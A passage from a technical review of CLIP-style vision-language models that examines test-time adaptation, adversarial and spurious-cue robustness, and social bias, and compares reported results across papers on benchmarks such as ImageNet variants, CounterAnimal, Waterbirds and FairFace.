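3. It averages the probabilities over those copies and adjusts the prompt vectors to make the average more decisive.
4. It classifies the image with the new prompt, then resets the prompt for the next image.

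The measure of indecision is the entropy of the averaged probabilities p̄ₖ:

H = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

Suppose a model must label a photograph of a dog as either "dog" or "wolf". It gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 for the full photograph, and 0.90 and 0.80 for two crops. The photograph's entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two classes, while the crops have entropies of 0.33 and 0.50. TPT keeps only the crops because their entropy is lower. Their average probability for "dog" is 0.85, which has an entropy of 0.42. TPT then adjusts the prompt to lower that entropy, which favours "dog" and may correct the photograph's label. If the confident crops had favoured "wolf", the same step would have reinforced the wrong label.

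TPT can improve semantic alignment by changing which class text is nearest to an image. But its entropy objective, like CLIP's own loss, does not reward closing the modality gap. Later methods build on TPT. *MINT*, by Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025), also adjusts prompts in the image encoder and keeps a memory of useful prompts from earlier test images.

### Two controlled comparisons

Papers have reported improvements from dozens of such methods, often by comparing their results with numbers copied from papers that used other prompts or model versions. For *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 of the methods on 15 datasets with the same models and prompt template and fixed rules for altering images. The table gives some of the results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. ZERO takes a vote among the altered copies on which the model is confident, without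 adjusting anything. BoostAdapter compares each image with stored features from earlier test images and from altered copies of the image itself.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.2% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 6.1 |
| TPT | 60.7% | 54.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% | 16.4 |
| ZERO | 60.4% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 34.8% | – |
| BoostAdapter | 60.9% | 53.7% | 59.3% | 37.2% | 25.0 |

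TPT averaged 43.8% accuracy on four shifted test sets including ImageNet-A, and BoostAdapter, the best of the later methods tested, averaged 44.9%, a gain of about one point after three years of work. TPT's gains are close to what its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. The logit calculation used for AlignCLIP puts TPT 0.6 points above expectation on ImageNetV2, 0.3 above on ImageNet-R and 0.7 below on ImageNet-Sketch.

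Calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 20 points. Every method measured made calibration worse on average, because making predictions more decisive raises confidence more than accuracy. ZERO has no entry because it produces votes rather than confidences.

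Test-time adaptation methods also transfer poorly to other models. On SigLIP, TPT raised average accuracy over ten specialised datasets only from 73.9% to 74.1%, and most of the other single-image methods lowered it. The benefits of training and test-time adaptation are also not fully additive. TPT raised accuracy on the specialised datasets by 0.9 points on a model with prompts already tuned on ImageNet, about half its gain on the original CLIP, and lowered it by 0.3 points on a model trained to resist adversarial attacks.

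*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines which parts of test-time adaptation methods produce the gains. It tests more than 20 methods on a larger CLIP model and groups them by what changes at test time.

| Method | What changes | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
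| TPT | The prompt | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | One offset per class text | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| ZERO | Only the voting | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| OnZeta | Estimates from earlier images | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

ZERO beats TPT by a point on natural shifts without adjusting any parameters, so the altered copies and the choice among them account for at least as much as the tuning does. In separate tests with one tuning step, using more copies raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the copies that the model classified confidently raised it by about 3.0 and 7.8 points, respectively.

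Huang and colleagues conclude that this evidence from the test images matters more than optimisation. The TPS results clearly support this, because steps after the first added less than 0.8 points. The TPT results support it less strongly, because going from 1 step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, slightly more than the extra copies did, though it took 15 times as long.

The tuning can also sharply reduce accuracy if errors accumulate. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT's prompt between images, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images.

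The best method depends on the type of shift. Small adjustments to the class texts work well on natural shifts, where the classes keep their meaning. Evidence from earlier images helps most with specialised classes such as aircraft models or land use. Corruptions change an image's basic statistics. Adjusting the normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the encoder, partly corrects for this.

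### Using texts as anchors for a second image model

Class texts can also serve as fixed reference points while the image side adapts. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026), Kim, Hwang and Cho combined CLIP with the image-only model DINOv2. They argue that because CLIP learned from language, it confidently matches a corrupted image to the nearest text, even when that text is wrong. Methods that reward confident predictions then reinforce the error.

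DINOv2 has no text encoder, so their method, CDIM, builds a DINOv2 embedding for each class from the current batch of images:

pₖ ∝ Σᵢ (xᵢ·tₖ) dᵢ

Here xᵢ is CLIP's embedding of image i, dᵢ is DINOv2's embedding of the same image, and tₖ is the text for class k. The class embedding pₖ is a weighted sum of the DINOv2 embeddings, with more weight on images whose CLIP embeddings are more similar to that of the class text. CDIM then averages the scores from CLIP and DINOv2.

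A smaller modality gap would not help here and might hurt. For example, if the DINOv2 embeddings of the dog and frog photographs in this article's first table are at right angles, the dog photograph has a cosine of 0.79 with the "dog" embedding and 0.65 with the "frog" embedding. If closing the gap raised all of CLIP's cosines by 0.70, the weights would become nearly equal, the two class embeddings would almost coincide, and the margin between the photograph's two cosines would shrink from 0.14 to 0.04.

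CDIM also has a new training objective. For each batch it minimises

L = mean of H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

where pᵢ now stands for the class probabilities of image i and p̄ for their average over the batch. The first term, which skips the 5% least confident images, favours decisive predictions. The second favours variety. If the model confidently put every image in the same class, both terms would be zero, but confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes give a loss of −2.3. A final correction lowers the score of any class that the model has been predicting too often.

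On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test images, CDIM reached 36.9% at the highest severity. CLIP scored 24.5% and the best earlier method 32.1%. The ablations start from TENT, a method that simply makes each prediction more confident by adjusting the normalisation layers:

| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| TENT | 25.2% |
| TENT with DINOv2's scores | 28.7% |
| New objective, CLIP alone | 33.8% |
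| New objective and class correction, CLIP alone | 35.0% |
| Full CDIM | 36.9% |

The new objective accounts for most of the gain, and DINOv2 adds only 1.9 points once the other parts are in place. Both the objective and the correction assume that all classes are about equally common. This holds for ImageNet-C but often not in practice, and Kim and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when classes are imbalanced.

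CDIM, the newest method, leads on corruptions but not clearly on natural shifts. It scored 63.3% on ImageNetV2, 79.2% on ImageNet-R, 50.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 55.5% on ImageNet-A. The average of these natural-shift scores, 62.0%, is a point below what Huang and colleagues measured for TPS with the same type of CLIP model, although the two papers used different code.

### Text subspaces and adversarial attacks

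COLA, a method from Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, treats adversarial attack as a failure of alignment. A tiny change to the pixels pushes an image's embedding away from the right text, and COLA tries to bring it back without any training. It collects 50 descriptions of each class, most of them from a language model, and finds the 256 directions in which their embeddings vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, it projects each image embedding x onto the subspace they span:

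Π(x) = UUᵀx

COLA then uses optimal transport to compare five views of the image with the 50 descriptions of each class. Optimal transport finds the matching between two weighted collections that has the smallest total distance, where the distance between a view and a description is 1 minus their cosine similarity. COLA predicts the class with the smallest total distance.

| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Four shifted sets, clean | Four shifted sets, attacked |
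|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 1.1% | 47.6% | 3.0% |
| COLA | 62.8% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 37.8% |

COLA's gains are very large under adversarial attack but only about half a point on natural shifts. Adversarial robustness is a different property from robustness to sketches or new cameras, so COLA is of little help with the main question here, robustness to natural shifts. Even the small gains are uncertain, because the paper reports two clean accuracies for COLA on ImageNet-A, 31.8% and 37.3%, in its results for two kinds of attack, and clean accuracy cannot depend on the attack.

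The projection is the part of COLA that restores alignment, but it seems to contribute little. In the ablation, adding it to optimal transport improved results under attack by only about 3 points. This may be because removing distortions at right angles to all the text embeddings doesn't change which text is nearest to a single view. If the subspace contained every text embedding, Π(x)·t would equal x·t for every text t, and the projection would affect the cosine similarities only through the length of the image embedding, which scales them all equally. Any benefit must come from discarding the minor text directions or from the way several views combine.

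Comparing several altered copies of an image probably contributes more to the defence. An attacker tunes the pixel changes to one exact image, so cropping or resizing can disrupt them. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, ZERO's vote among altered copies raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 0% to 38.9%, although TPT stayed at 0%. Those attacks targeted plain CLIP, not the defence. Zhu and colleagues likewise leave attacks adapted to COLA for future research.

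### Better alignment or better use of evidence?

Combining several predictions explains more of these gains than closer alignment does. WiSE-FT even works on a model that was never trained to match images with texts. Wortsman and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer trained on labelled images, matching its original classes to ImageNet's by hand. At α = 0.8, accuracy under shift was 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, and ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of that model's.

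Better calibration cannot explain accuracy gains in general, because TPT and its successors become more accurate while their calibration gets worse. Rescaling a model's confidence also leaves its top choice unchanged. But calibration can affect accuracy indirectly when a method learns from its own predictions. In CDIM's tests on corrupted images, TENT had a calibration error of 40 points and often trained on its own confident mistakes. CDIM's new objective reduced the error to 10.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 4.8.

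CDIM also provides the most direct evidence for alignment. Kim and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between each image and its correct class text while the model adapted to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The similarity drifted down under TENT, but under CDIM it stayed higher and recovered quickly after each change of corruption. Semantic alignment and accuracy improved together, but because the experiment compared whole methods, better predictions may have caused the higher similarity rather than the reverse.

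## Does weak alignment explain reliance on backgrounds and other misleading cues?

Contrastive vision-language models rely on misleading cues, and their accuracy often falls by 10 to 20 points when an animal appears against an unusual background. The main studies of this problem did not measure the modality gap or the alignment score, and their results fit an explanation based on the training data better than one based on weak alignment. Captions and backgrounds occur together in that data, so a model can match images with captions very closely and still learn to use the background.

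### How a caption comes to match the scenery

In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace reliance on misleading cues to captions that name only the main object. Most photographs of land birds show land behind the bird, but a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention it. Training rewards a model for matching that caption with anything that helps pick out the right photograph, including grass and trees. The caption's embedding can end up close to those of land scenery as well as those of the bird.

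They call this multimodal spurious bias and define it with two conditions. With v for the image embedding, u for the text embedding and s for the embedding of a feature that the caption leaves out, a model has the bias if

p(v|u) ≈ p(v|u, s)  and  p(u|v) ≈ p(u|v, s)

The idea is that the model already treats the land background as nearly certain, so stating it adds no information. Suppose a model gives a picture a 95% chance of showing land, and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 if the background is land and 0.2 if it isn't. Its overall probability for "landbird" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, close to the 0.9 it gives when the background is stated to be land. But a model that ignores backgrounds also meets both conditions, because stating the background doesn't change its prediction. Ye and colleagues rule this out only by adding the condition that s is nearly certain given the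 image or the text.

Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, consists of birds that researchers cut out and pasted onto land or water. Invented cosines for one duck show how the error arises:

| Photograph | Cosine with "waterbird" | Cosine with "landbird" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 0.27 | 0.24 | Waterbird, with probability 0.95 |
| Same duck on land | 0.25 | 0.26 | Landbird, with probability 0.73 |

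The new background moves each cosine similarity by only 0.02, but that is enough to change the model's answer. Ye and colleagues also prove that a biased model favours the wrong class for such a picture. Their proof assumes that the probability of the correct class is close to zero, which is nearly the same as assuming the result.

They describe the error as a misalignment between image and text. In this report's terms, it is a failure of semantic alignment, since the duck image is closest to the wrong text. It doesn't depend on the modality gap, since raising all four cosines equally would leave both answers unchanged.

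### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from unedited photographs. They collected 300 to 800 recent pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the pictures. For each animal on which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the pictures with the highest-accuracy background in an easy set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard set. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

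They describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as uncommon, although they chose them by accuracy, not frequency. A later count mostly supports this description. Among the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name, the easy background was more frequent for 36 of 44 animals. Some counts are tiny, and for Arctic foxes grass was slightly more frequent than snow.

CLIP models lost more accuracy than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table comes from a second version of the test, in which an ImageNet classifier chose the backgrounds.

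| Image encoder and training | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 64.0% | 40.7% | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Transformer with 32-pixel patches, CLIP | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Transformer with 32-pixel patches, ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Transformer with 16-pixel patches, CLIP | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
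| Transformer with 16-pixel patches, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Better data and larger models both reduced the drop. Among models with 16-pixel patches, the drop was 20.9 points with training on LAION-400M, 20.0 with the much larger LAION-2B, and 14.4 with DFN-2B, one of the filtered datasets described earlier. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it shrank from 20.0 points to 10.6 as the image encoder grew.

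### Objections to the comparison

The last column undermines the claim that ImageNet models are more robust, because they lose more accuracy than CLIP models when an ImageNet model chooses the backgrounds. Any model looks worse on a test built from its own mistakes, as with ImageNet-A. The two versions of the test together support the narrower conclusion that Wang and colleagues draw from this reversal, that models learn different misleading cues from different kinds of training data.

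The choice of prompt also matters. The original CounterAnimal evaluation used a single template, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 templates reduced the accuracy drop from 30.2 points to 23.5 for the model used to select the backgrounds. ImageNet models still generally did better, though they have the advantage of training on labelled examples of the same animals.

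It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to cut out each object, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it. For a large CLIP model, this reduced the difference between the easy and hard sets from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the difference remained without the backgrounds, so the hard photographs seem to be harder for other reasons too, such as the animal's pose.

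Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach an even lower estimate with a different method. It groups similar patches of an image, blocks the encoder from using each group in turn, and records how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. If the groups that cause the largest drops lie outside the object, the method counts an error as background-driven. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By that count, backgrounds explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two sets.

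This method probably misses many errors, because when two labels score similarly, a region can determine which one scores higher while contributing little to the total similarity. In the duck example, the bird could account for most of the 0.26 that "landbird" scores, and the method would then attribute the error to the bird, although the background changed the answer. Removing the background is a more direct test, though Rubinstein and colleagues also enlarged the animal, which may have helped separately.

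*From What to How* (2025), however, found that CLIP models were more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers were, and that larger CLIP models were more robust than smaller ones. The CLIP models did much worse when class names were ambiguous or images contained writing.

### Changing only the background

Photographs from iNaturalist differ in more than their backgrounds, so Agarwal and colleagues built a controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then varied the object's size, viewpoint, orientation or position in each of the 33,000 resulting images, for 396,000 images in all.

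Changing only the background lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The table shows part of the comparison of 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Same share with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 47.9% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
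| OpenAI CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 52.2% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP 2, 32-pixel patches | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| CLIP on LAION-2B, large | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| CLIP on LAION-2B, largest | 61.6% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| CLIP on DFN-5B, high resolution | 65.2% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

A more accurate model can still rely more on backgrounds. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than either of OpenAI's models in the table, but the background causes more than twice as large a share of its errors. Shrinking the object roughly doubles that share for most models, presumably because the object then fills less of the image.

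Agarwal and colleagues provide only weak evidence for their conclusion that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on backgrounds. For the same large image encoder, the share of background-driven errors was 15.7% after training on DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, 16.9% after LAION-2B and 17.1% after OpenAI's data. The edited images are also imperfect substitutes for photographs, because the editing model may distort an object while changing its surroundings. The model that lost 23.8 points made background-driven errors on only about 7.5% of the edited images.

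### Size and data across 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 released models to see which model features correlate with resistance to misleading cues. They used ImageNet and two datasets with known misleading cues. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the misleading cue. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the scenery and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead. The table gives the features' rank correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and with worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

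| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models do better on ImageNet but no better on the worst group in UrbanCars. Larger training sets correlate with better results on all three. With 80 prompt templates, the UrbanCars correlations became 0.19 for model size and 0.49 for training set size.

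Released models differ in many ways, which confounds correlations across them, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder. On average, a larger encoder raised performance by 2.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.2 on UrbanCars, but the UrbanCars results varied widely. For CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.8%, then rose to 70.0% and 78.4% as the encoder grew.

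These swings suggest that worst-group accuracy reflects more than reliance on misleading cues. For example, a model that ignores scenery but calls most vehicles "truck" would have very low worst-group accuracy. Zero-shot models are prone to such preferences because class texts differ in their average similarity to images. Testing a model on the same cars with and without the misleading scenery would separate this bias from reliance on scenery.

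Breaking these results down by cue helps reconcile them with those from CounterAnimal, where only the background varies and larger models did better. In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the second object was, and 0.16 when both were. The correlation between data size and accuracy was at least 0.50 in every case. Larger models may therefore cope better with misleading backgrounds, but not with misleading objects.

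Sarridis and colleagues also report a large effect of data quality. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, which is too strong a claim because the two groups contain different kinds of model and results within the CommonCrawl group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. Models trained on DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, a filtered and an unfiltered dataset from the same source, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered dataset led by 81.1% to 52.7%.

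### Choosing a better prompt

If the text sits too close to the scenery, a different wording might move it away. SAGE, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, tries 80 templates on each image and keeps the one that separates the classes most. For an image embedding v and class texts uᵢ, the separation score is

σ = maxᵢ cos(v, uᵢ) − minᵢ cos(v, uᵢ)

The method needs no training and no knowledge of the cue. But with two classes, σ is the top class's lead over the other, whether or not the top class is correct. For the duck on land, a template that gave "landbird" a lead of 0.04 would score higher than one that gave "waterbird" a lead of 0.03. Ye and colleagues therefore rely on an empirical pattern they found on CelebA, where templates with higher scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models they tested.

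The table shows results averaged over those five models. RoboShot asks a language model to name useful and misleading features, then adjusts the image embeddings. TIE* uses text descriptions of the misleading cue to guess which images contain it, then removes the cue's influence.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
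| Plain zero-shot | 84.1% | 36.7% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| RoboShot | 71.4% | 41.5% | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| TIE* | 84.3% | 38.4% | 76.7% | 69.8% |
| One random template | 87.8% | 40.1% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| All 80 templates averaged | 89.7% | 36.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| SAGE | 88.9% | 44.9% | 83.4% | 80.6% |

SAGE raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.2 points, but a random template alone raises it by 3.4. The benefit also varies between models. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, SAGE scored lower than a random template (41.3% versus 45.8%).

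Baselines differ even more between papers. Plain zero-shot classification with a large CLIP model has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 27.6% in tests by Ye and colleagues and 83.6% in tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, probably because they used different class texts. This 56-point difference is far larger than the gain from any method in the table, so worst-group figures are comparable only within a paper.

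### Removing the cue from the embeddings

A second kind of remedy finds the direction in the shared space that represents the cue and deletes it. If s is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the corrected image embedding and its similarity to a text t are

x′ = x − (x·s)s  and  x′·t = x·t − (x·s)(s·t)

In the duck example, let s be the direction from water to land. Suppose x·s is 0.1 for the photograph on land and −0.1 for the one on water, while s·t is 0.1 for "landbird" and −0.1 for "waterbird". Before any rescaling, the correction gives both photographs the same scores, 0.26 for "waterbird" and 0.25 for "landbird", so both are now classified correctly.

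The correction can also delete useful information. Ducks differ from sparrows in water-related traits, such as webbed feet, and some of that difference may lie along s. This may be why RoboShot's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by almost 13 points while its worst-group accuracy rose.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks image embeddings into learned concepts, uses text descriptions to find the misleading ones, and rebuilds the embeddings without them. Removing background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On wildlife camera photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also uses linear structure in the embeddings to make them insensitive to backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was nearly the same whether the background matched the class in 95% or 100% of images.

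Cutting the object out of its background removes the misleading cue before the image reaches the encoder. With this method, Rubinstein and colleagues raised the large CLIP model's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 100% on UrbanCars. These figures are upper limits, because the method used the correct label to decide which cut-out to classify. Without the label, it reached 86.8% and 95.2%. Since neither encoder changed, the class texts must already have matched the isolated birds and cars fairly well.

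### Fine-tuning with text

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. Some methods need labels for the cue as well as for the class. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning to avoid the need for cue labels.

Wang and colleagues tested whether better captions are enough to stop CLIP from relying on backgrounds. They fine-tuned it on objects from nine classes against coloured backgrounds, with each class usually paired with one colour. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour, as in "a photo of a dog in red background". Neither kind made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning without text.

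Another experiment used a perfect text encoder in case CLIP's own was the weak point. In one setting, the cue matched the class in 90% of training examples. On test data with the cue reversed, models trained with contrastive learning and with ordinary classification both scored 50.1%. This fits the theory of Xue and colleagues, in which captions help by describing the object in detail, and naming the background makes little difference.

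Image-only models can also learn to resist misleading backgrounds, so closer image-text alignment is not the only way to overcome them. Rubinstein and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies of about 90% on Waterbirds for ResNet-50 classifiers trained with methods designed to resist the background cue. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached 89.9%. These models learned from labelled Waterbirds images, so their results are not directly comparable with those of zero-shot CLIP.

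### A closely aligned model can still follow the cue

A model with strong image-text alignment can rely more on backgrounds than a model with weak alignment, as two hypothetical bird classifiers show. Both choose between two class texts whose embeddings are at right angles, and 95% of the birds in each class appear on their usual background. The first model uses only the background and gives each image the same embedding as the text for the class usually found on that background. The second uses only the bird, but its image embeddings have a cosine of just 0.20 with the correct text and 0 with the wrong one.

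| | Looks only at the background | Looks only at the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the means | 0 | 1.13 |
| Alignment score | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |

The better-aligned model misidentifies every bird on an unusual background. If the background matched the caption in every training pair, it could reach an alignment score of 1 without learning anything about birds.

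Wang and colleagues prove a related result for linear encoders. Let μ be the strength of the background signal relative to the object's, and p the share of training pairs in which the two agree. If the object's appearance has a variance of 1 and the background hardly varies, their formula for the error on images with the wrong background becomes roughly

error = 1 − Φ( (3 − 2μp) / 2 )

When p is close to 1 and the signals are equally strong, the error is 31%, which matches the 69% accuracy in Xue and colleagues' cow example. When the background signal is twice as strong, the error is 69%. The two papers therefore disagree more about how prominent backgrounds are than about contrastive training. Neither result depends on the modality gap.

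These measurements cannot directly show whether weak alignment explains reliance on misleading cues. Wang, Sarridis, Rubinstein and their colleagues measured accuracy, and Ye and colleagues measured only the differences between class scores. Agarwal and colleagues came closest by measuring which parts of an image produce its similarity to a text, but they did not relate this to the overall level of similarity. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* measured the modality gap, but it tested ordinary classification, not worst-group accuracy.

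The ImageNet classifiers are the best evidence against the alignment explanation. They have no text encoder, so a mismatch between images and texts cannot affect them, but they still lost 10 to 28 points on the two versions of CounterAnimal shown above. Which backgrounds misled a model depended on its training data.

Semantic alignment still matters, because a model that separated the two birds more clearly would need a stronger cue to mislead it. The duck on land gets the wrong label because "waterbird" led by only 0.03 on water, so the background's small effect was enough to overturn that lead. A smaller modality gap would not help, because the gap shrinks the lead and the background's effect by the same factor.

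Goel and colleagues' CyCLIP models would allow a more direct test, because they share their training data but differ widely in alignment score. If weak alignment causes reliance on backgrounds, the model with the lowest score should have the lowest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

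## Does closer alignment reduce social bias?

Closer alignment does not reliably reduce social bias. In the most direct test, nearly closing the modality gap made CLIP attach harmful labels to faces more often. A person's gender, age or apparent race can mislead a model just as a background can, because it often appears with certain captions. If captions containing "doctor" mostly accompany photographs of men, a search for doctors may return mostly men. Rebalancing the training data reduced this bias, though most of it remained.

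### How researchers measure it

One approach is to search a collection of faces with a neutral query, such as "a photo of a smart person", and compare the top k results with the whole collection. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, define a common measure of the imbalance as

MaxSkew@k = maxₐ log( fₐ / f′ₐ )

Here fₐ is group a's share of the top k results and f′ₐ is its share of the collection. Suppose men make up half the faces in a collection but 620 of the top 1,000 results. The skew is log(0.62/0.50) = 0.215 for men and log(0.38/0.50) = −0.274 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.215. A perfectly balanced result scores 0, and with two equal groups the score cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69.

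Another approach is to offer a classifier insulting labels alongside ordinary ones and count how often an insulting label wins. A third is the association test, which works directly on the embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* uses the effect size

d = ( mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

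X and Y are two groups of items, such as photographs of young and old people. For each item, s is its average cosine similarity to pleasant things minus its average cosine similarity to unpleasant ones. If s averages 0.02 for the young and 0.01 for the old, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then d is 0.5.

None of these measures depends directly on the size of the gap, because adding the same amount to every image-text cosine does not change s or the ranking of images or labels. A model's alignment score could therefore rise a great deal while its measured bias stays the same.

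A model with a low bias score on one collection of photographs may not score low when the mix of photographs changes. Ramos and colleagues grouped photographs of people by content and measured how unequally 29 CLIP models retrieved the right captions for men and women. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. Across the models, the rank correlation between overall bias and bias within a group was 0.59 for watermarked photographs but −0.01 for sports.

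### Moving the gap on photographs of faces

Liang and colleagues applied their plain shift to CLIP and tested it on 10,954 photographs from FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race. Fourteen of the labels CLIP could choose from combined a racial group with a gender, as in "a photo of a latino woman". They added four non-human labels, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three crime-related ones, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often CLIP chose one of these seven harmful labels.

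| | Gap of 0.07 | Original gap, 0.82 | Gap of 0.97 | Gap of 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| White | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.7% | 47.8% |
| Indian | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Latino | 11.9% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 16.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 21.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 40.8% |

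Widening the gap to 0.97 reduced harmful labels for every group. The paper reports a loss in accuracy of 0.0008, but its figures, 0.5817 and 0.5739, differ by 0.0078, or about 0.8 percentage points. For Black, Indian and East Asian faces, harmful labels fell by only 0.1 points, which is one or two photographs out of roughly 1,560 in each group.

Larger shifts in either direction increased harmful labels. Nearly closing the gap increased crime-related labels for every group, including from 2.8% to 11.8% for Latino faces. Widening it to 1.29 instead increased non-human labels, which were assigned to 40.5% of Black faces and 42.4% of White faces.

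The fixed bonus that a plain shift gives each label is a more likely cause of these harmful labels than the distance between images and texts. If distance were the cause, narrowing it should have reduced the harmful labels. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* linked this bonus to lost accuracy. Reversing the shift reverses the bonus, so narrowing the gap may favour "criminal" over "a photo of a latino man", while widening it may favour "animal". This would explain why the two directions produced different harms, but the paper did not test labels like these.

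The label a face receives also depends on how well the competing labels match it. White faces received crime-related labels most often, perhaps because web captions seldom mention that someone is white, which would make "a photo of a white man" a weak match. That would be a failure of semantic alignment caused by incomplete captions, and moving all the embeddings together would not fix it.

### Different biases in images and texts

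*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) ran association tests separately on CLIP's image and text encoders and found different biases. The image embeddings significantly associated men with careers, while the text embeddings showed biases about race and about gender and science. The association between gender and science in the image embeddings was small, not significant and opposite in sign to the one in the text embeddings.

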